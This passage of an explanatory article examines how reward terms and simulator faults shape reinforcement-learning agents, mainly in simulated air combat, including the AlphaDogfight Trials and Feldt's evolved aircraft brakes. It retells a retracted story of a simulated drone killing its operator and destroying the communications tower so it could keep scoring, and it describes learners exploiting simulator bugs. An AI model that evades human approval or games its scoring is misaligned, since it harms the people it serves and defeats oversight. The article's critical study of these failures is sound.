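| Head-on pass | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Flying directly apart | −1 | 0 | 0 |

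Each of the two simple terms has a best possible value of 0. The track-angle term reaches it in a head-on pass, and the adverse-angle term reaches it when the aircraft are flying directly away from each other. Only the relative-position term specifically rewards the tail chase. But it does not depend on distance, so on its own it would give the same score for trailing an opponent at ten miles as at half a mile.

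The closure term rewards approaching from behind. It is the closing speed in feet per second divided by 500, scaled down as the range falls to discourage the aircraft from flying past its opponent. Closing at 200 feet per second earns about 0.39 points a step at 5,000 feet and less than 0.01 at 1,000 feet. A too-close penalty of up to 2 points a step, applied within about 800 feet of the opponent's tail, also discourages flying past. On its own, this penalty would favour keeping well away.

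The score has two gun terms. In the control-zone policy, the first gives 3 points a step while the opponent is within 1 degree of the aircraft's nose and roughly 1,000 to 2,900 feet away. This term would favour any shot from any side. The second takes away 3 points while the aircraft is within 2 degrees of the opponent's nose, at roughly 400 to 4,100 feet. The penalised zone is therefore wider and longer than the rewarded one. A learner scored only on the second term could get a perfect score by running away.

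Finally, the hard-deck penalty subtracts up to 4 points per step when the aircraft is below about 1,300 feet, which is 300 feet above the deck. The best way to avoid it is to climb and stay high.

The shooters' reward keeps the gun and hard-deck terms, drops closure and the too-close penalty, and replaces relative position with the track-angle term. It also raises the normalised track angle to the power 4/9, which increases the penalty for small aiming errors. For example, the penalty for pointing 18 degrees off target is 0.36 instead of 0.1.

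### The same shot from behind and from the front

Suppose an aircraft is well above the hard deck, with its nose pointed exactly at an opponent 2,000 feet away. If it is directly behind the opponent at matching speed, the control-zone policy earns 1 point for position and 3 for the gun, a total of 4 per step. If the two aircraft are head-on, the policy loses 1 point for position and the two gun terms cancel, so its total is −1 per step.

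The conservative shooter earns 0 for its track angle, the maximum, whether it is behind its opponent or head-on. Within gun range, it earns 3 points from the gun when behind and 3 minus 3, or 0, when head-on. Outside gun range, the two positions score the same.

Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, and attribute this to the missing adverse angle. The angle still counts in the penalty for being in the opponent's sights, but only within 2 degrees of the opponent's nose. A shooter that comes in 5 degrees off the nose gets the full 3 points and no penalty, exactly as it would from directly behind. The control-zone policy would get only 2 points there. Both of the aggressive shooter's gun terms grow at close range, but the reward for its own gun grows faster than the penalty for the opponent's. Between about 1,150 and 1,600 feet, even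 an exact nose-to-nose pass earns it slightly more reward than penalty.

These totals follow the written description of the reward, which differs from the printed formulas. In the formulas, the penalty for being in the opponent's sights has a minus sign in front, but its size factor is also negative, at −3, so the aircraft gains 3 points for being aimed at. The distance factor in the too-close penalty seems to be the wrong way round, so the aircraft loses 2 points for being more than 800 feet behind the opponent. The written description also includes a penalty for letting the opponent close in from behind, but the printed closure term is practically zero in that position.

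| Policy | Behind, as described | Behind, as printed | Head-on, as described | Head-on, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | +4 | +2 | −1 | +5 |
| Conservative shooter | +3 | +3 | 0 | +6 |

Under the formulas as printed, both policies would score higher head-on than from behind. The errors are almost certainly misprints in the article, not mistakes in the program that trained the agent. Pope and colleagues describe the conservative shooter as avoiding the opponent's gun at all distances, and a learner that earned points for being in the opponent's sights would have had no reason to avoid them. Still, one reversed sign is enough to make a score favour the opposite manoeuvre, even if the rest of the formula looks normal.

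Experts, including a former pilot, also watched playbacks of the policies, and the team reshaped the rewards until the behaviour looked right. The team did not treat head-on attacks as a defect, because it wanted policies with different strengths and the contest's gun did the same damage from any side.

Its records also show why designers accept shaping. The team evaluated 13 versions of the agent in 300 fights each. One version trained its selector on only the two gun terms, which come closest to the contest's own scoring, and won 91 more fights than it lost. Two later versions used the same three flying policies but also trained their selectors on the track-angle and hard-deck terms. They won 119 and 126 more fights than they lost. Their starting positions in training also differed from the earlier version's, so the extra terms may not explain the whole gain.

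### Bonuses that a learner can collect again and again

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it rode in loops. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) retell this case and that of a robot footballer which, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

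The loop raises the score when a bonus for getting closer to the goal has no matching penalty for moving away. If a rider gains 1 point for every metre of approach and loses nothing on the way back, a loop that goes 10 metres closer and returns adds 10 points per lap for as long as the rider doesn't reach the goal.

Pope and colleagues' closure term has this weakness when used alone. Suppose an aircraft closes from 5,000 to 1,000 feet behind its opponent, overshoots, lets the range open again while it is in front, and circles back. The approach earns about 210 points at any speed, because a slower approach takes more steps. The aircraft would lose the same 210 points if it dropped back while still behind the opponent, but the term switches off when it is in front, so it keeps them. In the full reward, the relative-position term subtracts 1 point a step, or 50 a second, while the aircraft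 is in front, so a little over four seconds there cancels the gain. This protection depends on the balance between the two terms, so a designer who changed one weight could remove it without noticing.

A learner can also collect more reward by prolonging the fight. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. None of the three flying policies is rewarded for winning. The conservative shooter earns about 2.95 points a step from its gun at both 1,200 and 2,700 feet, although the simulated gun does six times as much damage at the shorter range, so it has no incentive to move in and finish the fight. Pope and colleagues describe a policy that tends to hold a firing position even when the damage is low.

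Repeated penalties create the opposite incentive, because crashing can lose fewer points than staying in the fight. A conservative shooter with an opponent on its tail and in range loses 4 points a step, or about 400 points over ten seconds with the team's discount factor. If the aircraft is already near 1,300 feet, it could dive through the hard deck at 500 feet per second, lose roughly 200 points on the way and end the fight. The complete agents showed no sign of having learned this in the evaluation fights, where none of the 13 versions lost more than 5 fights in 100 to the deck against any opponent.

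Other air combat scores also have terms that a learner can score on repeatedly. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis on computer-flown opponents for pilot training, describes a dogfight score by Leuenberger and Wiering that gave up to 0.1 points a step for altitude. Destroying an opponent took five hits, worth 5 points each, so 250 steps at maximum altitude earned as much as a kill. The bonus was meant to keep a beginner in the air, and Toubman does not report any learner exploiting it.

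Giving a bonus only once prevents this kind of accumulation, but the bonus can still teach a learner the wrong behaviour. Toubman cites a robotic hand that received an intermediate reward for grasping a block it was supposed to stack. In one case, it learned a grip that made stacking impossible.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the shaping reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives

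F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that adding F never changes which policies are optimal. It also works in the other direction. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) summarises it, this is the only kind of added reward that keeps the optimal policies the same whatever the dynamics of the environment.

A loop of three positions shows why. In this example, a neutral position has potential 2, a position behind the opponent has 5, and an overshoot has 3. The aircraft moves from neutral to behind the opponent, overshoots, and returns to neutral. The table uses γ = 0.9 and compares F with a simple bonus that rewards any rise in potential but does not penalise a fall.

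| Move | Bonus for rises only | F |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to behind | 3 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| Behind to overshoot | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3 |
| Overshoot to neutral | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 |
| Whole lap, discounted | 3 | −0.54 |

Laps repeated for ever are worth 11.1 points with the simple bonus and −2 with F. Staying in the neutral position loses 0.2 points a step under F, which also adds up to −2. Every endless route from the neutral position has the same total under F, because each potential is added once and subtracted once, except the first, which is only subtracted. F therefore cannot make one of these routes better than another.

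The discount factor in F is easy to leave out. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes its navigation reward as potential-based, but the formula rewards the reduction in distance since the previous step, with no discount factor. In the loop above, plain differences of 3, −2 and −1 have a discounted value of 0.39 a lap, because the gain comes before the losses. That is far less than 3, but the learner still gains from each lap, and the theorem no longer applies.

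Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared a rises-only bonus with a potential-based one. Their learner had to cross a small grid to a goal through the only opening in a line of walls or lava, and it could see only the squares around it. With the rises-only bonus, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned about 2 points, while the reward for reaching the goal was less than 1. None of the 20 runs with that bonus learned the task, and the trained policies went in loops in almost every test. Most runs learned the task when the bonus used the same distances in potential-based form.

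### What the theorem does not repair

The theorem shows that potential-based shaping does not change which policies are best under the original reward, so it cannot correct a flaw in that reward. If the original reward gives a head-on shot as many points as a shot from behind, the best policy will treat the two shots as equally good, with or without shaping.

This limits its use for a reward like Pope and colleagues'. Their terms are meant to change the best policy, which is how they obtained three different styles of flying. If they had used the relative-position value as a potential, moving from a head-on position to one behind the opponent would earn about 2 points once, and losing that position would subtract them. This would guide the learner towards that position but give it no lasting reason to prefer an attack from behind. Designers who want that preference have to put it in the main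 score. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so with a kill reward that increases the closer the attack is to coming from directly behind. A learner cannot collect this reward repeatedly by circling, because it can destroy each opponent only once.

The same applies to the curiosity rewards of discovery-driven learners. Forbes and colleagues convert these rewards into potential-based form, which stopped learners from settling on a worse policy in two small test environments. The conversion works by keeping the curiosity reward from changing which policy is best. This suits a learner with a task to finish, but not one whose designers want novelty for its own sake.

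When an episode ends, no later potential cancels the last one, so a learner could gain reward by ending in a state with a high potential. The standard correction sets the potential to zero at the end. But if the other potentials are negative, as they are when a designer uses minus the distance to the goal, any step that ends the episode, even a fatal one, then brings an immediate bonus. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, 53 per cent of early training episodes ended in lava with a straight-line distance potential, compared with 23 per cent without shaping. The bonus for dying made no difference over a whole episode, because the shaping total was the same for every episode that ended in lava or at the goal, but a new learner responds to immediate rewards before it has learned the long-term ones. Early in training, a combat potential with negative values could similarly encourage a learner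 to fly into the hard deck.

The theorem also concerns only which policies are best, and does not guarantee that training will find them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms this shaping has the same effect as giving the learner initial estimates of how good each action is. Bad estimates can therefore waste a lot of training. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, the straight-line potential ignored obstacles and did not help the learners, while one that followed the shortest open path raised final success from 76 to 93 per cent. But in an easier task with a narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while every run without shaping succeeded. The researchers tested whether the cause was a small bonus that the formula gives at every step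 when potentials are negative. Reversing the bonus did not fix the problem, and the cause is still unknown.

Many designers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct shaping. Forbes and colleagues cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that potential-based shaping also preserves the Nash equilibria of a contest between several learners, which makes it more attractive for dogfights. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner can gain by changing only its own policy.

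### Three scores for the same missile fight

Toubman tested how much the choice of score matters by training the same kind of learner on three scores. Two red aircraft learned to fight one blue aircraft with missiles in a two-dimensional simulator without gravity or aerodynamics. For each encounter, the learner built a new script from a list of weighted if-then rules. Afterwards, it raised or lowered the weights of the rules that had contributed, according to the score.

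Blue followed fixed scripts in four scenarios. In the basic one, it fought back but did not dodge missiles. In the other three, it waited for a closer shot, took evasive action, or switched between all three behaviours. The first missile to destroy an aircraft normally ended the encounter, and if no aircraft had been destroyed after ten minutes, red lost.

The first score was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second added credit for the use of time and missiles:

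- A losing team received up to 1/8 for the share of its missiles it had fired and up to 1/8 for how long it had lasted.
- A winning team received 3/4, plus up to 1/8 for saving missiles and up to 1/8 for winning quickly.

The best score for a loss was therefore 0.25, earned by a team that fired all eight missiles and survived the full ten minutes without winning. The worst score for a win was 0.75, earned by a team that fired all eight and won at the last moment. This gap matters because the extra terms reward opposite behaviour in defeat and victory. A losing team could raise its score by wasting missiles and stalling, but not to the level of a win.

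The gap between win and loss scores ensures that any win scores higher than any loss, but a policy that wins less often can still have a higher mean score. For example, one policy might win 50 per cent of its encounters, averaging 0.9 for wins and 0.2 for losses, while another wins 60 per cent, averaging 0.8 for wins and 0.05 for losses. The first policy's mean score would be 0.55, and the second's would be 0.50.

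Scores that add points at every step may have no such gap. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* gives a win 1,000 points with a weight of 0.3, and gives the positional advantage at each step a weight of 0.4. If that advantage can reach 1, 750 steps of perfect positioning are worth as much as a win, before discounting.

Toubman's third score rewarded a team for its missiles' probability of destroying their target, instead of for the result, and let the encounter continue. With a win-or-lose score, a good shot can fail by bad luck and count against the rules that produced it. In this simulator, a missile that reaches its target is certain to destroy it after a flight of up to 50 kilometres. Beyond that distance the probability falls, reaching zero at 80 kilometres. If a team's first missile had a probability of 0.1, the team received 0.1, and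 0.9 remained available. If its second had a probability of 0.8, the team received another 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, for a total of 0.82.

The final win rates, averaged over 150 training runs for each combination, were as follows:

| Score | Basic | Close range | Evasive | Mixed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | .715 | .645 | .571 | .609 | .635 |
| With time and missile terms | .728 | .610 | .574 | .586 | .625 |
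| Missile kill probability | .792 | .723 | .683 | .660 | .715 |

Toubman gives the size of the experiment as 75,000 encounters, but the numbers of runs and encounters in the thesis come to 75,000 for each score, or 225,000 in all. The third score was significantly better than the first two, which did not differ from each other by a statistically significant amount. These results measure how well each score taught the learner to win. They do not measure specification gaming, and Toubman reports no case of it in the experiment.

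Toubman concludes that the extra terms for time and missiles probably caused the second score's disappointing result. A more specific reason may be the rule that turned scores into weight changes. It subtracted 0.5 from the score and multiplied by 100, but never lowered a weight by more than 25. A loss scored between 0 and 0.25, which would have given a change of −50 to −25, so the limit made every loss exactly −25. The credit for losing slowly or firing more missiles, which was supposed to help a beginner that rarely won, therefore had no effect on the weights. Wins raised the weights by 25 to 50, whereas under the simple score they always raised them by 50.

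The third score did better without adding a new goal. Its total is the probability that the team's missiles would have ended the fight before the opponent's did, so it measures the same thing as the win-or-lose score but averages out the luck of individual missiles. Some of the improvement may have come from letting encounters continue after a hit, which gave the learner more shots to learn from.

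## Head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

Heron Systems won the AlphaDogfight Trials largely by flying straight at its opponents and shooting as the aircraft approached each other, a tactic that military training rules forbid human pilots to use. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the contest from September 2019 to August 2020 as a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution, a programme to build pilots' trust in AI. Eight teams had less than a year to develop their agents. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the goal was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated dogfight. Pilots mostly use those manoeuvres to get behind an opponent, but an agent could win the contest without doing so.

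### What the damage rule rewards

Inside the gun's 2-degree cone, at distances from 500 to 3,000 feet, the damage per second is (3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500, where d is the distance in feet. Because the damage depends only on distance, a shot from directly in front does as much damage as one from directly behind at the same distance.

Suppose two aircraft fly at each other at 750 feet per second each, so they close at 1,500 feet per second. They cross the 2,500 feet of the zone in 1.67 seconds. The damage rate rises evenly from 0 to 1 over that time and averages 0.5, so a perfectly aimed pass does 0.83 units of damage. An aircraft that sits 1,500 feet behind its opponent does 0.6 units a second and needs about 1.4 seconds to do the same damage.

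| Attack | Seconds of firing | Damage to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, broken off at 2,000 feet | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Head-on, broken off at 1,500 feet | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Head-on, broken off at 1,000 feet | 1.33 | 0.53 |
| Head-on, held to 500 feet | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Held 1,500 feet behind the opponent | 1.39 | 0.83 |

The last 500 feet of a full pass add as much damage as the first 1,500, so an agent gains a great deal by turning away late.

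Once an aircraft is in position, a head-on attack takes about as long as an attack from behind, but the head-on position is much easier to reach. The championship rounds began from positions that gave neither side an advantage. From there the aircraft soon meet and pass each other, which is called the merge, and either one can take a head-on shot as they approach. Getting behind a competent opponent can take many turns and may never happen.

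The opponent can shoot back during a head-on pass, and two agents with perfect aim would do each other equal damage. But a small difference in aim is enough to win. Suppose both aircraft start with 1 unit of health. One keeps its nose on target for the whole pass, and the other gets its nose on target only at 2,000 feet. The first does 0.83 units of damage and the second does 0.70, so the first has 0.30 units of health left and the second has 0.17. If the first aircraft wins at the next merge, the result counts the same as a win without damage. Pope and colleagues describe no effect of damage except the loss of health. In a real exchange of cannon fire on that scale, both aircraft might be lost.

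An agent also wins if its opponent drops below the hard deck, so it could win by luring the opponent down instead of shooting it. This rule had little influence on the agent that Pope and colleagues entered for Lockheed Martin. Only 8 of its 191 wins in their evaluation fights came from the opponent dropping below the hard deck.

### What Heron's agent did

According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Over the three-day finals, it destroyed 213 computer-flown opponents and lost 16 times.

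On the last day, Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final, according to DeMay and colleagues. They describe aggressive and highly accurate gun attacks from the front as key to its success. In Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, Heron engineer Benjamin Bell said that in the final both aircraft were often pointing at each other and doing damage, and that Heron won when Lockheed's aim was off by one degree.

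Bell also linked the accuracy to how often the agent used its controls. He told Aviation Today (2020) that it acted about ten times a second, while most competitors seemed to act about fifty times a second. With fewer chances to correct itself, the agent had to choose a path that would keep the opponent inside the cone for the next few seconds. Bell thought this made its flying smoother and more certain.

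Heron then fought a human pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, and won 5–0. In the first four fights, the agent won quickly at the merges. In the fifth, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. The Next Web reports that Banger also tried to drag the agent down towards the ground. For a while this kept the agent from aiming its gun at him.

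Five wins against one pilot are weak evidence of how large the agent's advantage was. An agent that won 80 per cent of its fights would win five in a row about a third of the time, and an evenly matched one about 3 per cent of the time. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, and Pope and colleagues report that it took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side. Heron's result therefore did not depend on something peculiar to one company's training. But both agents had learned in the same simulator under the same damage rule, so their similar results do not show that the tactic would work elsewhere.

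### Why pilots do not train this way

In training, pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or directly face off, the Center for Public Integrity reports. It says this distance is required because close passes risk accidents and because a pilot who destroys an opponent at very short range may fly into the debris and suck metal into the engine. A US Air Force (1998) supplement for units in the Pacific already refers to a minimum attack range of 500 feet in air-to-air training.

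An air force that loses two aircraft in an exercise has gained nothing, so it will ban even a tactic that might be worth the risk in war. The US Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020) is explicitly a set of training rules, and one of its purposes is to provide a safe training environment. Breaking a training rule therefore does not show that the tactic Heron's agent used was bad, although debris is just as dangerous in combat.

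Commander Price, who led a Navy F/A-18 squadron, explained in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* that Navy training prohibits gunshots from the front because two aircraft pointed at each other can easily collide. Most pilots therefore do not have the habit of shooting on the way into a merge. Price also considered it a low-probability shot for a human, who would have about three seconds to judge the opponent's plane of motion, the range and how far to aim ahead, while trying not to hit the other aircraft. He counted 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by its opponent, Banger.

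The human match was a weaker test of the tactic than the score suggests, because Banger used methods that pilots develop under rules against frontal gun attacks and had only five fights to learn a defence. A pilot who had practised against such attacks might do better.

If the agent had kept 500 feet away, its head-on attacks could have done much less damage than the 0.83 units that the contest allowed. This estimate assumes that both aircraft fly at 750 feet per second and can turn at nine times the force of gravity, a load that Price describes as extremely taxing. If only one aircraft turns away, it has to start turning about 2,700 feet from the other to pass 500 feet to the side, and by then a head-on attack has done about 0.01 units of damage. If both turn away in opposite directions, they can wait until they are about 1,900 feet apart, when the attack has done 0.16 units.

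The tactic made near-collisions almost unavoidable. The formula gives no damage inside 500 feet, so the agent had no direct incentive to get that close. But an aircraft that keeps its nose on an oncoming opponent until they are 500 feet apart has only a third of a second before they meet, and in that time even the hardest turn moves it only about 16 feet aside.

### Perfect information

DeMay and colleagues list the agents' error-free information about their opponents among the contest's unrealistic features. According to Aviation Today, Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who commentated on the broadcast, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but told viewers that such perfect information never exists in a real war.

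To be inside the cone, the opponent has to be within 1 degree of the nose, which at 2,000 feet is 35 feet to either side. If the agent's estimate of the opponent's position were off by more than that, the opponent could be outside the cone. An aircraft in a steady position behind its opponent has many seconds to notice and correct such an error, while one in a head-on pass has less than two. Perfect information therefore helped both kinds of attack, but probably the head-on attack more.

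Banger received much of the same information as the agent, because DeMay and colleagues designed the virtual reality display to match the agent's inputs. It showed the range, the closing speed and the opponent's position. But a human has to read the display and act on it, and Bell acknowledged that a headset is a poor substitute for looking around a real sky. The simulation did help Banger by removing the physical strain of a turn at nine times the force of gravity.

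### A tactic, an exploit or an artefact

Bell defended the head-on attack as a legitimate tactic. He said that a manoeuvre can frighten human pilots and still be effective, and that trust has to come from success in tests. The attack broke no rule of the contest and worked against a wide range of opponents. If Heron's objective was to win, its agent did so fairly, as Eurisko's strange fleets did in the *Traveller* tournament.

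The objection is that the contest ignored risks that any air force would consider. Pope and colleagues' description of the rules does not mention collisions or debris. The Lockheed team penalised its agent for flying too close only when it was behind its opponent. Training under these conditions does little to discourage an agent from head-on near-misses.

Bell's description of the agent's risk-taking shows the effect of another missing penalty. He said that the agent gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and avoiding damage to itself, and would enter a neutral merge with a 51 per cent chance of a kill. If every merge destroys exactly one of the aircraft, the agent's kills exceed its losses by an average of 0.51 − 0.49, or 0.02, per merge. An air force that values its own aircraft and pilot at twice the value of the enemy's would lose an average of 2 × 0.49 − 0.51, or 0.47, times the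 value of an enemy aircraft and pilot per merge, so it would want the agent to attack only when the chance of a kill was above two in three. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety.

Javorsek raised the third possibility, that the agent had benefited from a fault in the simulation. According to Verdict, he said after the match that the result did not rule out the agent "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had considered, and that there had been "some peculiar behaviours". He told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust simulation and modelling alone. He did not identify a particular fault.

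According to Verdict, the simulated aircraft could not make turns that a real F-16 could not withstand, which makes a gross error in the flight model less likely. The gun was much less realistic, because it fired no bullets and an agent never had to aim ahead of a moving target. This simplification matters most when the target crosses from side to side. In an exact head-on pass, the target hardly moves across the line of fire, so a real gun would need little correction for its movement.

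The missing costs explain the near-misses best, because the damage formula alone is enough to make a late turn pay. They do not explain the agent's accuracy, which may be partly a real skill and partly a product of perfect information. More than one explanation can therefore be right, and they predict different results if someone changes one part of the contest at a time:

| Test | If the tactic is sound | If it exploits missing costs | If it depends on an artefact |
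|---|---|---|---|
| Count collisions and debris damage as losses, then retrain | The agent still attacks head-on | It turns away much earlier or gives up the attack | Little change |
| Add realistic errors and delays to the agent's information | It still hits often | It still hits often | Its hits fall sharply if perfect information was the cause |
| Fly the same agent in an independently built simulator with the same rules | It still wins | It still wins | It loses its advantage |

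Retraining matters in the first of these tests because rescoring the old fights would show only how often the existing agent would have died, not whether a learner trained to account for the danger could find a safer version of the same attack. The second test needs errors of realistic size, since enough noise would spoil any gunnery.

Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could fight the agents. Those fights could show whether pilots learn to defend against frontal attacks, but with the same rules and simulator they could not reveal a missing penalty or an artefact. Pope and colleagues planned to add imperfect information and other aircraft models to their own simulations, which bears more directly on those problems. Real flights could settle more. An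 AI-flown F-16, the X-62A, later met a human pilot's jet nose to nose, but Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* puts their closest distance at 2,000 feet. Under the contest's formula, a pass has done only 0.13 units of damage by that distance.

### The drone that was said to attack its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a much more alarming story about a military learner. The society published an account of the talk, and The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the relevant passage.

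Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone earned points by destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say over each attack and sometimes refused permission. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

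On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the society, but he maintained that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events had happened as Hamilton first described them, and could not establish where the thought experiment came from.

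A simple example reproduces the logic of the story. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 1 point each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys scores 7, while one that kills the operator and attacks all ten scores 10. A 5-point penalty for killing the operator lowers the second score to 5, so obeying is better again. But the drone can still score 10 by destroying the tower and attacking every site, because destroying the tower has no penalty. Each new penalty blocks one way around the operator's refusals, but the drone still gains points if it finds another.

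This result depends on whether the drone may attack when it receives no signal from the operator. If it may, cutting off the operator raises the score. But if every attack needs explicit approval, the drone can't earn points without the operator, so it does best by protecting the link. Hamilton's account gives the human the final decision, but the story makes sense only if the drone can attack without that decision. The War Zone raised a similar question before the correction, and also asked why the designers would rely on lost points instead of making an attack on friendly forces impossible.

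A thought experiment of this kind can show that a particular score would favour a terrible action, but not how often a learner would find that action, because no learner took part. A learner would have to be able to target the operator or the tower, try doing so during training, and receive the higher score often enough to learn from it, all of which the inventor of a story can assume.

To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, researchers need to know how many training runs there were and how many of them produced it. For the behaviour Hamilton described, both numbers are zero, because he withdrew the claim that a test had taken place. The many news reports don't change this, since they all go back to one talk. Heron's near-collisions are less dramatic, but they happened in recorded fights, so other people can watch and count them.

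## Errors in the simulator and weaknesses in the opponent

A score can measure exactly what the designers want and still select a manoeuvre that works only in training. The simulator and the opponent together determine the result of each action. If either responds wrongly to an unusual action, a learner that happens to try it scores points just as it would for good flying. Training does not distinguish such a fault from real physics, because exploiting either one raises the score.

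### The aircraft brake with the perfect score

In the late 1990s Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, used evolutionary search to write programs that stop aircraft on a runway. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the task. An arriving aircraft hooks a cable, which pulls tape off two drums, and the program sets a new brake pressure on the drums for every 10 metres of cable. It must handle aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second.

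The score added up penalties, so a perfect program would get zero. It covered four requirements:

- The aircraft must stop near a target distance, and in any case within 335 metres.
- The force on the cable or tape must not exceed 360 kilonewtons.
- The pilot must not experience more than 2.8 times the force of gravity.
- The force on the hook must stay within the aircraft's structural limit.

This was a sensible description of a good brake. The first requirement prevents a controller from scoring well by hardly braking, and three others limit the braking force. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, it almost immediately produced nearly perfect controllers, which seemed to stop even heavy bombers easily. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

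Two accounts of what Feldt found give different causes. In the collection's version, the controllers created forces too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot. In Feldt (2002), *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, the controllers returned "not-a-number", a special value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and the simulator did not handle it correctly. Feldt is also one of the collection's many co-authors, so both versions probably go back to him.

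The 2002 version is closer to the events and fits better with how the controllers and the score worked. The controllers calculated with floating-point numbers, which normally become infinity when they grow too large, rather than rolling over as integers do. A force of zero would also have let the aircraft run off the end of the tape, which the score penalised heavily.

A value of not-a-number could have avoided every penalty, because any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. Suppose a simulator moves the aircraft forward while its speed is above zero, then adds a penalty if the force went above 360 kilonewtons. A brake pressure of not-a-number makes the force and the speed not-a-number too. Both tests then come out false, so the simulator stops as if the aircraft had halted and adds no penalty. The two versions may even describe the same fault, since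 dividing one infinity by another also gives not-a-number.

The exploit soon spread through the whole population, which made it easy to notice, but a person still had to trace one simulated landing step by step to find the cause. Feldt's team fixed the fault, reviewed the rest of the simulator and restarted the experiment. On average, the 80 controllers in the 1998 article met all the requirements in 87 per cent of 10,000 test landings, and the best one met them in 96 per cent.

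Their failures also made physical sense. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) analysed 400 controllers from the same system. They tended to brake light, fast aircraft too hard and to let some of the highest-energy aircraft overrun. Some controllers did better on one problem but worse on the other, as one would expect if the programs were really braking the aircraft.

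In 1998 Feldt warned that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, because it judges every program and is therefore a single point of failure. Published cases are a poor guide to how often such errors occur. Feldt quotes Peter Bentley, another researcher in evolutionary computing, who observed that developers add a constraint to block each loophole and never report the bug.

### Free energy from coarse time steps

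A simulator calculates motion in small jumps of time. The simplest way to do this, the Euler method, assumes that speed and force stay constant during each jump, which creates a small error whenever they change. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the error adds energy. Each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω (omega) measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωh is 0.1, ten steps add about 10 per cent to the energy. If the weight oscillates five times as fast, ten steps multiply the energy by more than nine. Slow motion therefore looks right when an engineer checks it, while fast motion gains energy from nowhere.

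Karl Sims found this kind of error in the 1990s when he was evolving virtual creatures made of connected blocks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that his first simulator used the Euler method, and some creatures learned to swim at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Others exploited an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Sims wanted fast swimmers and high jumpers, and his score measured swimming speed and jump height. After he repaired the physics, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed it.

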